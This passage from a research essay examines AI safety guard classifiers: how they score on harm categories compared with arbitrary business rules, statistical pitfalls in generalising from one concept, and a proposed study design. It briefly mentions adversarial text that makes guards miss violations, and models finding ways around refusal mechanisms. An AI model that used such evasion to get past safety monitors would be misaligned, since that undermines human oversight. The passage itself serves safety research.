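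Redwood's injury task may not depend on the mechanisms that lead a model to help with crimes or turn on its user, since describing a sword fight does neither. Orgad and colleagues took their harmful answers from requests for content such as malware and hate speech, and did not test whether the pruned models could still write a violent story. A current assistant might link fictional wounds with the requests it has learned to refuse, or it might treat them as ordinary storytelling. A researcher could test this by pruning the weights for harmful requests and counting the injuries in the stories the model then writes.

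## Safety classifiers on harm categories and on arbitrary rules

A guard model is a classifier that judges whether a prompt or an answer breaks a policy. Redwood's injury filter was a guard for a single concept. Most later guards are trained on a fixed list of harms, such as violence, hate speech and fraud. Some newer ones take their rules as input, so a company can use them to try to enforce any rule it writes, such as a ban on insults or discounts. Researchers have tested both types on harmful content and on rules with no moral weight, which helps show whether harm is easier or harder to recognise than an arbitrary subject.

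### How developers train and score a guard

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes how a team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, trained a guard. The team collected prompts and answers from public safety datasets. One large language model labelled each text for risk and explained its judgement, and a second model checked the result. Some of the new labels contradicted the original ones, for example by calling a text safe when its source had called it unsafe. The team removed some of these conflicting examples, about 10% of the data. It then trained a language model to maximise:

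log P(label | policy, text) + log P(explanation | label, policy, text)

The first term rewards the correct label, and the second rewards a good explanation of it. Users can set the confidence threshold at which the guard blocks a prompt or an answer. The team's tests used 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for answers.

To see how researchers score a guard, suppose it checks 1,000 answers, of which 100 break a rule.

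| | Breaks the rule | Keeps the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Guard flags it | 60 | 20 |
| Guard passes it | 40 | 880 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that really break the rule, which is 60/80, or 75%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking answers that the guard flags, which is 60/100, or 60%. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 67%. The guard is right about 94% of all answers, but a guard that flagged nothing would be right about 90%, so plain accuracy is not very informative when violations are rare.

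F1 depends on how common violations are in the test. If half the answers break the rule, a guard that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 67%. If only a tenth break it, the same guard has an F1 of 18%. Two F1 scores are therefore hard to compare unless violations are about equally common in both tests.

### Differences among harm categories

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 texts from eight fields, including social media, finance and law. They took their rules from over 150 real policies. For each rule, they had language models write texts that broke it, then rewrite those texts to comply without changing the subject. A guard therefore can't score well just by recognising a sensitive subject.

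The standard deviation of F1 across harm categories was generally more than 10 percentage points. The table gives average scores for some of the categories in Instagram's rules. The last column covers the five guards with the best overall results on Instagram.

| Category | All 19 guards | Five best guards |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment of protected groups | 64% | 86% |
| Sexual solicitation | 58% | 82% |
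| Malicious code | 54% | 81% |
| Violent threats and incitement | 53% | 77% |
| Graphic violence and gore | 45% | 78% |
| Drugs, weapons and regulated goods | 43% | 71% |
| Brands and intellectual property | 33% | 61% |
| Identity misrepresentation | 24% | 47% |

These are plain averages of the scores Kang and colleagues list for each guard. In their text, they report somewhat higher averages, 71.5% for hate speech and 27.3% for identity misrepresentation.

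Violence falls in the middle of the table. Guards detected it less well than harassment of protected groups and much better than false identities. On Discord, the average was also lower for violent and graphic content (53%) than for hate speech (61%). Testing guards only on violence would give a fairly typical result for a harm category, but would not show how badly the same guards do on some of the others.

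Some of the averages include guards that barely worked. The smallest version of LlamaGuard 3, a guard from Meta, scored between 42% and 53% in every Instagram category, with an average of 47%. It caught 44% of violations on average. A guard that flagged 44% of texts at random would also score 47% on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts. LlamaGuard therefore seems to have been guessing, which would explain why its scores hardly varied.

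Other gaps depend on what the developers trained the guard to catch. The first LlamaGuard scored 77% on harassment of protected groups but only 8% on graphic violence, probably because it had learned to flag threats and crimes rather than gore. Later versions covered more, and between the first and the fourth, the score for misinformation rose from 5% to 69%, while the score for harassment fell from 77% to 73%. The later guards also used newer language models, but a general improvement would not have helped one category so much and the other not at all. The first version probably did badly on misinformation because it was trained on few examples of it.

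Kang and colleagues also attacked the five most advanced guards by adding text designed to make them miss violations. On rules from the EU's AI Act, the attacks succeeded less often for practices the law prohibits, such as subliminal manipulation, than for less strictly regulated ones, such as bias in insurance. The researchers suggest that the prohibited practices have clearer meanings and that developers have trained guards less thoroughly on the others, but their results don't separate these explanations. "Severe" here refers to legal status, so the finding may not apply to differences in physical harm, such as between a bruise and a murder.

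### Rules with no link to harm

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) collected 5,000 rules that a business might give its chatbot. One requires the phrase "leader in innovation" whenever the chatbot discusses the company. Others forbid discounts, limit returns to orders from the last 60 days, or require a link to a customer survey at the end of each conversation. A few more closely resemble harm categories, such as a rule against mentioning warfare.

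The researchers combined these rules into 40,000 training policies and wrote a separate test of 543 conversations with new rules. The guard classified each conversation by whether the chatbot had broken any rule in its policy. The table compares F1 on this test with the average on six harm benchmarks.

| Model | Type | Harm | Varied rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 | Conventional guard | 72.1% | 13.1% |
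| WildGuard | Conventional guard | 80.0% | 20.9% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Conventional guard that reasons first | 81.5% | 22.0% |
| ShieldGemma | Conventional guard | 54.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | General model | 68.8% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | General model | 76.9% | 70.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | Guard trained on harm and varied rules | 81.1% | 73.1% |

The conventional guards were good at detecting harm and very poor at applying the new rules, while the general models did reasonably well at both. Arbitrary rules could be harder for a guard that has learned about harm, but the tests also differ in complexity, so WildGuard's drop from 80% to 21% can't be attributed to content alone. A typical policy in the new test had 10 rules and came with a three-turn conversation, while the harm benchmarks mostly involve judging whether one short exchange is harmful.

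The way the researchers presented the rules may also have lowered the scores. LlamaGuard received the whole policy as a fifteenth category, "Policy Violations", after 14 kinds of harm, and may have given it little weight. GuardReasoner scored 51.1% when it answered immediately, more than twice its score when it reasoned first. Its reasoning was trained on harm data and may have focused on whether the conversation was harmful.

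A test that separates content from complexity would need simple and complicated versions of both harm rules and arbitrary rules. "Never describe an injury" and "never mention seashells" are equally simple. Adding "unless the user asks about first aid" to the first and "unless the user asks about beaches" to the second would make them equally more complicated. If guards did worse on the seashell rule in both the simple and the complicated versions, content would be a much better explanation.

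### Training on equal amounts of data

Hoover and colleagues came closer to isolating content by training copies of Qwen3-4B on equal numbers of harm examples and varied-rule examples. They also gave each copy a round of reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples from the same source, then measured F1 on one harm benchmark and on their own test.

| Training examples | Harm | Varied rules |
|---|---|---|
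| None | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| 40,000 about harm | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| 40,000 with varied rules | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| 40,000, half of each | 77.2% | 66.7% |
| 80,000, half of each | 74.5% | 71.8% |

Training on varied rules raised the harm score by 27 points, although the training data did not include the usual harm categories. Training on harm raised the varied-rule score by less than 7 points. Recognising harm therefore seems to depend partly on a general ability to compare a text with a rule, which a model can learn from rules about discounts and surveys. However, the model trained on varied rules still scored almost 12 points lower on harm than the copy trained on it, so examples of harm also help.

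Some of the improvement came from learning to reason. When the researchers trained the model on 40,000 varied-rule labels without worked reasoning or reinforcement learning, its harm score reached only 53.2%. It scored 75.9% on varied rules, about the same as when training included worked reasoning and reinforcement learning.

The two datasets were the same size, but the varied-rule examples came from tens of thousands of different policies, whereas the harm examples used simple ones such as "Do not print harmful content". A model that sees few policies can learn to ignore the policy and judge only the text. The variety of the rules might therefore explain why the training transferred so well. If so, harm data written as thousands of different rules might transfer just as well. Each dataset also covers many concepts, so this experiment can't show whether a classifier needs more examples to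 learn a harmful concept, such as injuries, than a harmless one, such as hats.

Training on varied rules also helped with instructions about form. Hoover and colleagues had guards check whether Ministral-8B's answers followed the explicit instructions in a benchmark and explain any violation so that the model could try again. DynaGuard's feedback raised the model's accuracy from 57.3% to 63.8%, while feedback from three conventional guards did not raise it.

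### Changing which content the rules forbid

A guard that follows its policy should change its verdict when the policy changes. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional guards instead learn shortcuts that link a text's surface features to a fixed label. They trained a guard on texts whose correct label depended on the policy supplied. A harmful text could become acceptable if the policy no longer covered it, and a harmless one could become a violation if a new rule banned it.

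The test has four groups of 500 examples. Half the examples are harmful under the usual policy and half are harmless. A newly written rule forbids half of each kind, and no rule in the test's policy applies to the other half. The results below are for SingGuard when it reasons before answering, and they treat every error as a wrong verdict.

| Content under the usual policy | Flagged when no rule applies | Flagged when a new rule forbids it | Difference |
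|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 27.8% | 75.8% | 48.0 points |
| Harmless | 8.4% | 57.0% | 48.6 points |

Adding a rule made almost the same difference to how often SingGuard flagged content, whether the rule covered harmful content or was arbitrary. SingGuard caught 75.8% of violations of the rules about harmful content and 57.0% of violations of the arbitrary rules, but it was also more likely to flag harmful content that its policy allowed. It seems to have a tendency to flag harmful content regardless of the policy, and the rule adds to that.

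The four general models that Bai and colleagues tested also caught fewer violations when the content was normally harmless. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, caught 38.0% of these, against 52.4% when the content was normally harmful. Yet for all four, adding the rule raised the flagging rate by 3 to 9 points more for harmless content. The researchers used different texts and rules in each group, so differences of this size may not mean much. Still, the test gives no evidence that guards apply a rule less well because it concerns something harmless. Detections alone would have given the opposite impression, so a comparison of a guard on violence and on a neutral subject should measure false alarms too.

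Familiar categories can also make a new policy harder to follow. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports one test with new rules for an online shop, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property, and another that widened or narrowed existing risk categories.

| Model | New shop rules | Changed risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 91% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 77% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 92% | 71% |
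| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 95% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 49% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 81% | 66% |

All six models did worse on the changed categories, where most flagged too much. YuFeng-XGuard's precision was 99% on the shop rules but 65% on the changed categories. A model that has learned what a category usually covers may have trouble applying a different definition, just as models had trouble when researchers swapped the meanings of the plus and minus signs. But a small change to a definition affects only borderline texts, so the test with changed categories probably also contained more of them.

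### Unclear boundaries

More training data would not settle cases where people disagree about what a rule covers. The conflicting labels that the Alibaba team found suggest such disagreement, since public datasets apply different standards of harm. A classifier might therefore score low in a category because the people or models that labelled the test disagreed, rather than because it failed to recognise the content.

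Arbitrary rules can be unclear too. Hoover and colleagues give the example of a rule covering any discussion of fish processing. A user asks how to keep farmed fish healthy in hot weather. Under the labelling instructions, this falls outside the rule but gets an ambiguity score of 5 out of 10. Deciding whether the rule applies here is much like deciding whether a vampire can be injured in Redwood's task.

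The researchers reduced such disagreement by removing ambiguous rules. People then checked 743 of the more difficult training examples and agreed with the automatic labels on 92.6% of them. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About half of these examples broke their policy, so chance agreement was roughly 50% and kappa was (0.926 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.85. On 25 examples from the test set, the human annotators all agreed with one another.

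Hoover and colleagues compare their annotator agreement score of 0.85 with a score of 0.72 for WildGuard's data. The WildGuard score uses a different measure and concerns whether an answer is a refusal, so it does not show that people agree less about harm than about business rules. Hoover and colleagues' own figures cover all the rules together. Agreement for each category would be more useful, because a researcher could then compare violence with a neutral subject on which annotators agreed equally often. Without that match, if a test had removed ambiguous arbitrary rules but kept ambiguous harms, harm would look harder to classify.

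### Rules that depend on the whole conversation

Some rules are clear but hard to apply because no single sentence breaks them. In one of Hoover and colleagues' examples, a gym's chatbot must not reveal when members have appointments. It refuses a direct question about a particular member. The user then asks for morning slots if that member has a session on 15 August, and afternoon slots otherwise. The chatbot offers morning slots, which reveals that the member has a session that day. A guard has to connect the offer with the condition in the request, and none of the wording is alarming.

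In another example, a rule forbids bringing up tax-haven topics such as shell companies, and the chatbot recommends a business in the Cayman Islands that sells seashells. The recommendation is allowed, but a guard that relied on the words "Cayman" and "shells" would make the opposite mistake and flag it.

Violations can be easier or harder to detect in a conversation than in a single message. For rules about computer code and cybersecurity, Kang and colleagues found that nearly all the guards they compared did better on conversations, by more than 5 points on average. A reply that helps with an attack can make the purpose of an innocent-sounding request obvious. On one set of finance rules, however, LlamaGuard 4's score fell from 57% on requests alone to 35% when the replies were included.

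The form of a rule can matter a lot even when its subject is harmless. DynaGuard-8B misjudged 73.4% of test examples that needed factual knowledge, 60.7% of those with rules in several clauses and 53.4% of those that involved counting. It misjudged only 1.4% of examples with industry-specific rules and none of those chosen for their length. The 543 examples covered 16 kinds of difficulty, so each group was small, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A rule that the chatbot must transfer a user who says "representative" four times is harder for this guard than most industry-specific rules, though neither kind concerns harm.

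## How far a result from one concept can be generalised

Guard models do much better on some kinds of content than on others, and steering and unlearning are just as uneven. A researcher who has tested a method on only one concept therefore can't tell how well it will work on others. Repeating the test many times would give a more precise result for that concept, but wouldn't show how much results vary between concepts.

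### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have faced this problem with words. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Herbert Clark (1973) argued that results from a few words do not automatically hold for language in general. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell an example that Clark took from earlier work by Coleman. Suppose people are, on average, equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter tests a group of people on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. Another picks different words and finds that people do better on the verbs. Each could repeat the experiment with the same words and new participants and get the same result, because each list happens to contain some unusually easy words. But neither result holds for nouns and verbs in general. The experimenters treated their choice of words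 as a fixed effect (constant across the population) when it was a random effect (varying from one sample to another).

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to measure how often this mistake produces false positives. In extreme cases, tests that ignored one source of variation gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should, which is at least half the time for a test designed to give them 5% of the time. Tests that allowed for variation among both words and people were too cautious when that variation was small. Wike and Church also commented on Clark's argument, and Clark and three colleagues replied in 1976. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) write in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that the argument profoundly affected how psychologists analysed experiments on language and memory.

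*The generalizability crisis* (Yarkoni, 2022) extended the argument to the rest of psychology. Psychologists usually treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, but few do the same for their pictures, tasks or laboratories, even when they mean their conclusions to apply to other ones. Yarkoni argues that they therefore make sweeping claims that their statistics don't support. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes a similar point about brain scans. Most researchers would doubt a study that compared five very different people with five others, but many compare equally small sets of pictures or words.

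Ball and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-4, now an old model. They asked it to count how often "mango" appeared in a 20-word list of mangoes and peaches, and it was right in 48.2% of 500 trials. When they replaced the words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", accuracy fell to 29.6%. The usual margin of error for the first figure, about 4 points, covers only the variation among lists of mangoes and peaches. With ten-word lists, the two pairs gave nearly the same accuracy. Ball and colleagues conclude that people's intuitions are a poor guide to which changes will matter to a model, so a researcher can't assume that a concept is typical of neutral concepts because it seems unremarkable.

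### Why more trials do not help

A simple model shows how much one concept can reveal. Let y be the result of trial j on concept i:

y = μ + c_i + e_ij

Here μ is the average effect across all the concepts of interest, c_i is how far concept i differs from that average, and e_ij is the noise in a single trial. Let σc be the standard deviation of the differences between concepts and σe the standard deviation of the noise. If a researcher draws K concepts at random and runs n trials on each, the variance of the overall mean is:

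σc²/K + σe²/(Kn)

Running more trials per concept shrinks the second term but not the first, which stays at σc² if the experiment uses only one concept. The researcher also can't estimate σc from a single concept, so they can't tell how serious the problem is.

Suppose σc is 10 percentage points, a little less than the typical spread among harm categories in Kang and colleagues' test of guards, and there are enough trials to make the noise negligible. The standard error of the mean is then 10 points with one concept and 10/√10, or about 3.2 points, with ten. But if the mean of the ten is used to predict the result for an eleventh, the typical error is √(10² + 10²/10), or about 10.5 points, because testing other concepts doesn't reduce the eleventh's own difference from the average.

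The table adds noise, assuming each trial is a pass or fail with a success rate near 50%, so σe is about 50 points.

| Concepts | Trials on each | Standard error of the mean | Typical error for one new concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11.2 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

A hundred trials spread over ten concepts estimate the average better than 10,000 trials on one.

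The last two columns have different uses. Someone who wants to know how well a method works across many rules needs the mean. A developer who plans to use the method on one new rule, such as a rule against deceiving users, needs to predict the result for that rule. If ten concepts had an average failure rate of 30%, the 95% range would be about 24% to 36% for the mean but 9% to 51% for a new concept. Toy safety tasks are usually meant to inform decisions like the developer's. Even the wider range is probably too narrow for that purpose, because deception is not a random draw from the events that researchers put in toy tasks.

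The formula is also valid only if the concepts' differences from the average are independent. Stabbing, punching and poisoning may all be harder or easier than average for the same reason. If the differences have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for ten concepts is 7.4 points instead of 3.2, and adding more kinds of violence cannot bring it below 7.1.

Whether a comparison of two methods generalises depends on how much the difference between them varies across concepts. Suppose adversarial training reduces failures by 10 points more than ordinary training on average, and each method's results have a standard deviation of 10 points across concepts. If the two methods' failure rates have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 4.5 points. Assuming the differences are normally distributed, the ranking would then reverse on about 1% of concepts.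 With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be 10 points and the ranking would reverse on about 16%. The modest form of the structure view could therefore be right even if failure rates vary a lot, as long as the two methods' rates rise and fall together.

### Which concepts the average covers

A sample has to come from some population, and it is hard to say what the population of concepts is. *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), a reply to Yarkoni, objects that nobody can define the set of all the ways to turn a psychological idea into an experiment. Rules for language models have the same problem, because nothing lists every rule that a developer might want a model to follow in the way that a dictionary lists nouns. As a result, μ has no clear meaning for "rules in general". A researcher can avoid this by choosing a narrower population, such as events that one sentence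 of a story can describe, and limiting the conclusion to it.

The other reply, *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), argues that generalisation depends on theories that explain what different cases have in common, and that repeating an observation in many settings cannot replace them. This is a good reason to explain the differences between concepts as well as average over them. If researchers knew that prior probability and boundary clarity explained three-quarters of the variance between concepts, the unexplained spread would fall from 10 points to 5, and they could make a useful prediction about an untested rule. But they would need results from many concepts to learn this, because any theory about the differences between concepts fits the results from a single concept equally well.

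### Claims that need only one concept

A single concept, however unusual, can be enough to show that something is possible or that a universal claim is false. More trials on that concept are then useful, because the only doubt is whether the result is real.

Several findings from toy tasks therefore still hold. The Purple Problem shows that a perfect definition is not enough to make a trained model keep a rule under attack. The experiment with invented symbols shows that a model can develop a refusal mechanism, and a way around it, without any concept of harm. Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison of unsafe advice with flattery shows that an advantage on one bad habit does not always carry over to another.

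A single counterexample cannot establish how often something happens, how large an effect is, or which rule will fail next. Kim and colleagues' broader conclusion, that methods which fail on "purple" are unlikely to cope with complicated rules, needs evidence about how difficulty varies among rules. A counterexample must also meet the conditions of the claim it is meant to refute. The injuries missed in Redwood's study, for example, are a poor test of whether a model keeps a rule it understands.

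If the aim is a method that works for every concept, successes are less informative than failures, because one real failure shows that the method falls short. At the usual 95% confidence level, a method that works on one randomly chosen concept could still fail on up to 95% of the others. If it works on ten out of ten randomly chosen concepts, it could still fail on up to about 26%. It would take 59 successes in a row to bring this limit below 5%.

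### A study that could separate the positions

To test whether harmful meaning matters, researchers could compare harmful, neutral and invented concepts using versions of Redwood's story task that each forbid a different event. The harmful event might be one character injuring another, and the neutral event might be one character serving another a drink. The invented event might be "velling", which happens when one character picks something up while another is speaking.

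Velling is an odd category made of ordinary parts, and it isn't just a familiar concept under a new name. Characters in ordinary stories sometimes vell, so researchers can find story openings that make velling likely. This avoids having to teach the model about velling through fine-tuning, which could make the comparison unfair.

The three kinds of rule need to be alike in other ways, and matching language is hard. *Studying Individual Differences in Language Comprehension* notes that even single words differ in frequency, length, the age at which people learn them and how many similar words exist, all of which can affect how people process them. Whole sentences differ in more ways still. The researchers should therefore measure the most important properties before training anything. The study could run as follows:

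1. **Choose the concepts.** List many harmful and neutral events, and have a program create invented ones by pairing ordinary actions with unrelated circumstances. Give every definition two conditions and no exceptions, so that the rules are about equally complex. For injury, for example, someone must get hurt and another character must cause it.
2. **Match boundary clarity.** Ask three people to judge the same 200 story endings for each concept. Keep concepts on which their agreement, corrected for chance, is between 0.8 and 0.9. Then pick 20 concepts of each kind at random from those that remain.
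3. **Match prior probability.** Let the model continue each opening freely 50 times and count how often the event occurs. For every concept, use equal numbers of openings with rates near 10%, 30% and 50%, and check that each opening has a good ending without the event. Measure the rates again on fresh endings, because some openings will have reached their target by luck.
4. **Train the models.** Use a small open model in two versions, one only pretrained and one with refusal training, and repeat the previous step for each version. Train separate copies on each rule with ordinary examples and with adversarial ones, using the same number of labels. Run everything twice from different random starting points, which makes 480 short training runs.
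5. **Test the results.** Measure how often each copy breaks its rule on new openings, and again when a program has a fixed number of attempts to find openings that defeat it. Record how often the model avoids related events that the rule allows, and whether the stories are still any good.

An AI judge could score most of the endings, but it might label too many of them harmful. People should check a random sample for every concept and use the results to correct the rates.

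Researchers' expectations can also bias their choice of concepts. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* identifies the choice of test items as one of many decisions that can produce false positives. Matching can introduce bias too, because the harmful events that remain may be unusually mild or rare. The researchers should publish the full list of candidate concepts, the reasons for every exclusion and the planned analysis before they train the models.

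For the analysis, they could extend the earlier formula:

failure rate = average + kind + method + (kind × method) + concept + (concept × method) + noise

They would fit this separately to each version of the model. The terms for individual concepts are random effects, so the results can apply to concepts outside the study. *DEPART* (2026), for example, analyses language models this way, using random effects for combinations of 7 models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. It leaves out the three-way combination because, with only one result for each, a real difference could not be distinguished from noise. The second run in step 4 avoids that problem for the combination of concept and method.

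If results for concepts of the same kind have a standard deviation of 10 points, a study with 20 concepts of each kind would estimate the gap between two kinds with a standard error of √(10²/20 + 10²/20), or about 3.2 points. It would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 9 points. With only one concept of each kind, the standard error would be 14 points, so even a large gap would be weak evidence that the two kinds differ.

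The possible explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Gaps between kinds of concept | Adversarial compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Only structure matters | None in either version of the model | The same advantage on every concept |
| Structure decides which method is better | Possible | The same method wins on nearly every concept |
| Refusal training makes harm different | Harmful concepts stand apart, mainly in the refusal-trained version | The winner may change for harmful concepts in that version |
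| Pretraining makes harm different | Harmful concepts stand apart in both versions | The winner may change for harmful concepts in both versions |
| Familiar concepts are different | Invented concepts stand apart in both versions | The winner may change for invented concepts |
| Each concept has its own quirks | Small, with a wide spread within each kind | The winner changes for some concepts of every kind |

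The content view does not predict the direction of a gap, since a learned association with harm could make a rule easier or harder to keep. Ray's conjecture separately predicts that models will break rules of every kind more often on the openings where the event was more likely to begin with.

If the three kinds gave equal results, the 95% margin would still be about 6 points in either direction, so the study could rule out a large effect of harmful meaning but not a small one. The result would also come from a single family of models, and the same arithmetic applies to models as to concepts, so researchers would have to repeat the study on several other families before applying its conclusions to models in general.

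Running only the 20 neutral concepts first, with both methods on the pretrained version, would reduce the initial work to 80 training runs. This would show how much results vary when harm is not involved, and so how many concepts the full comparison needs.
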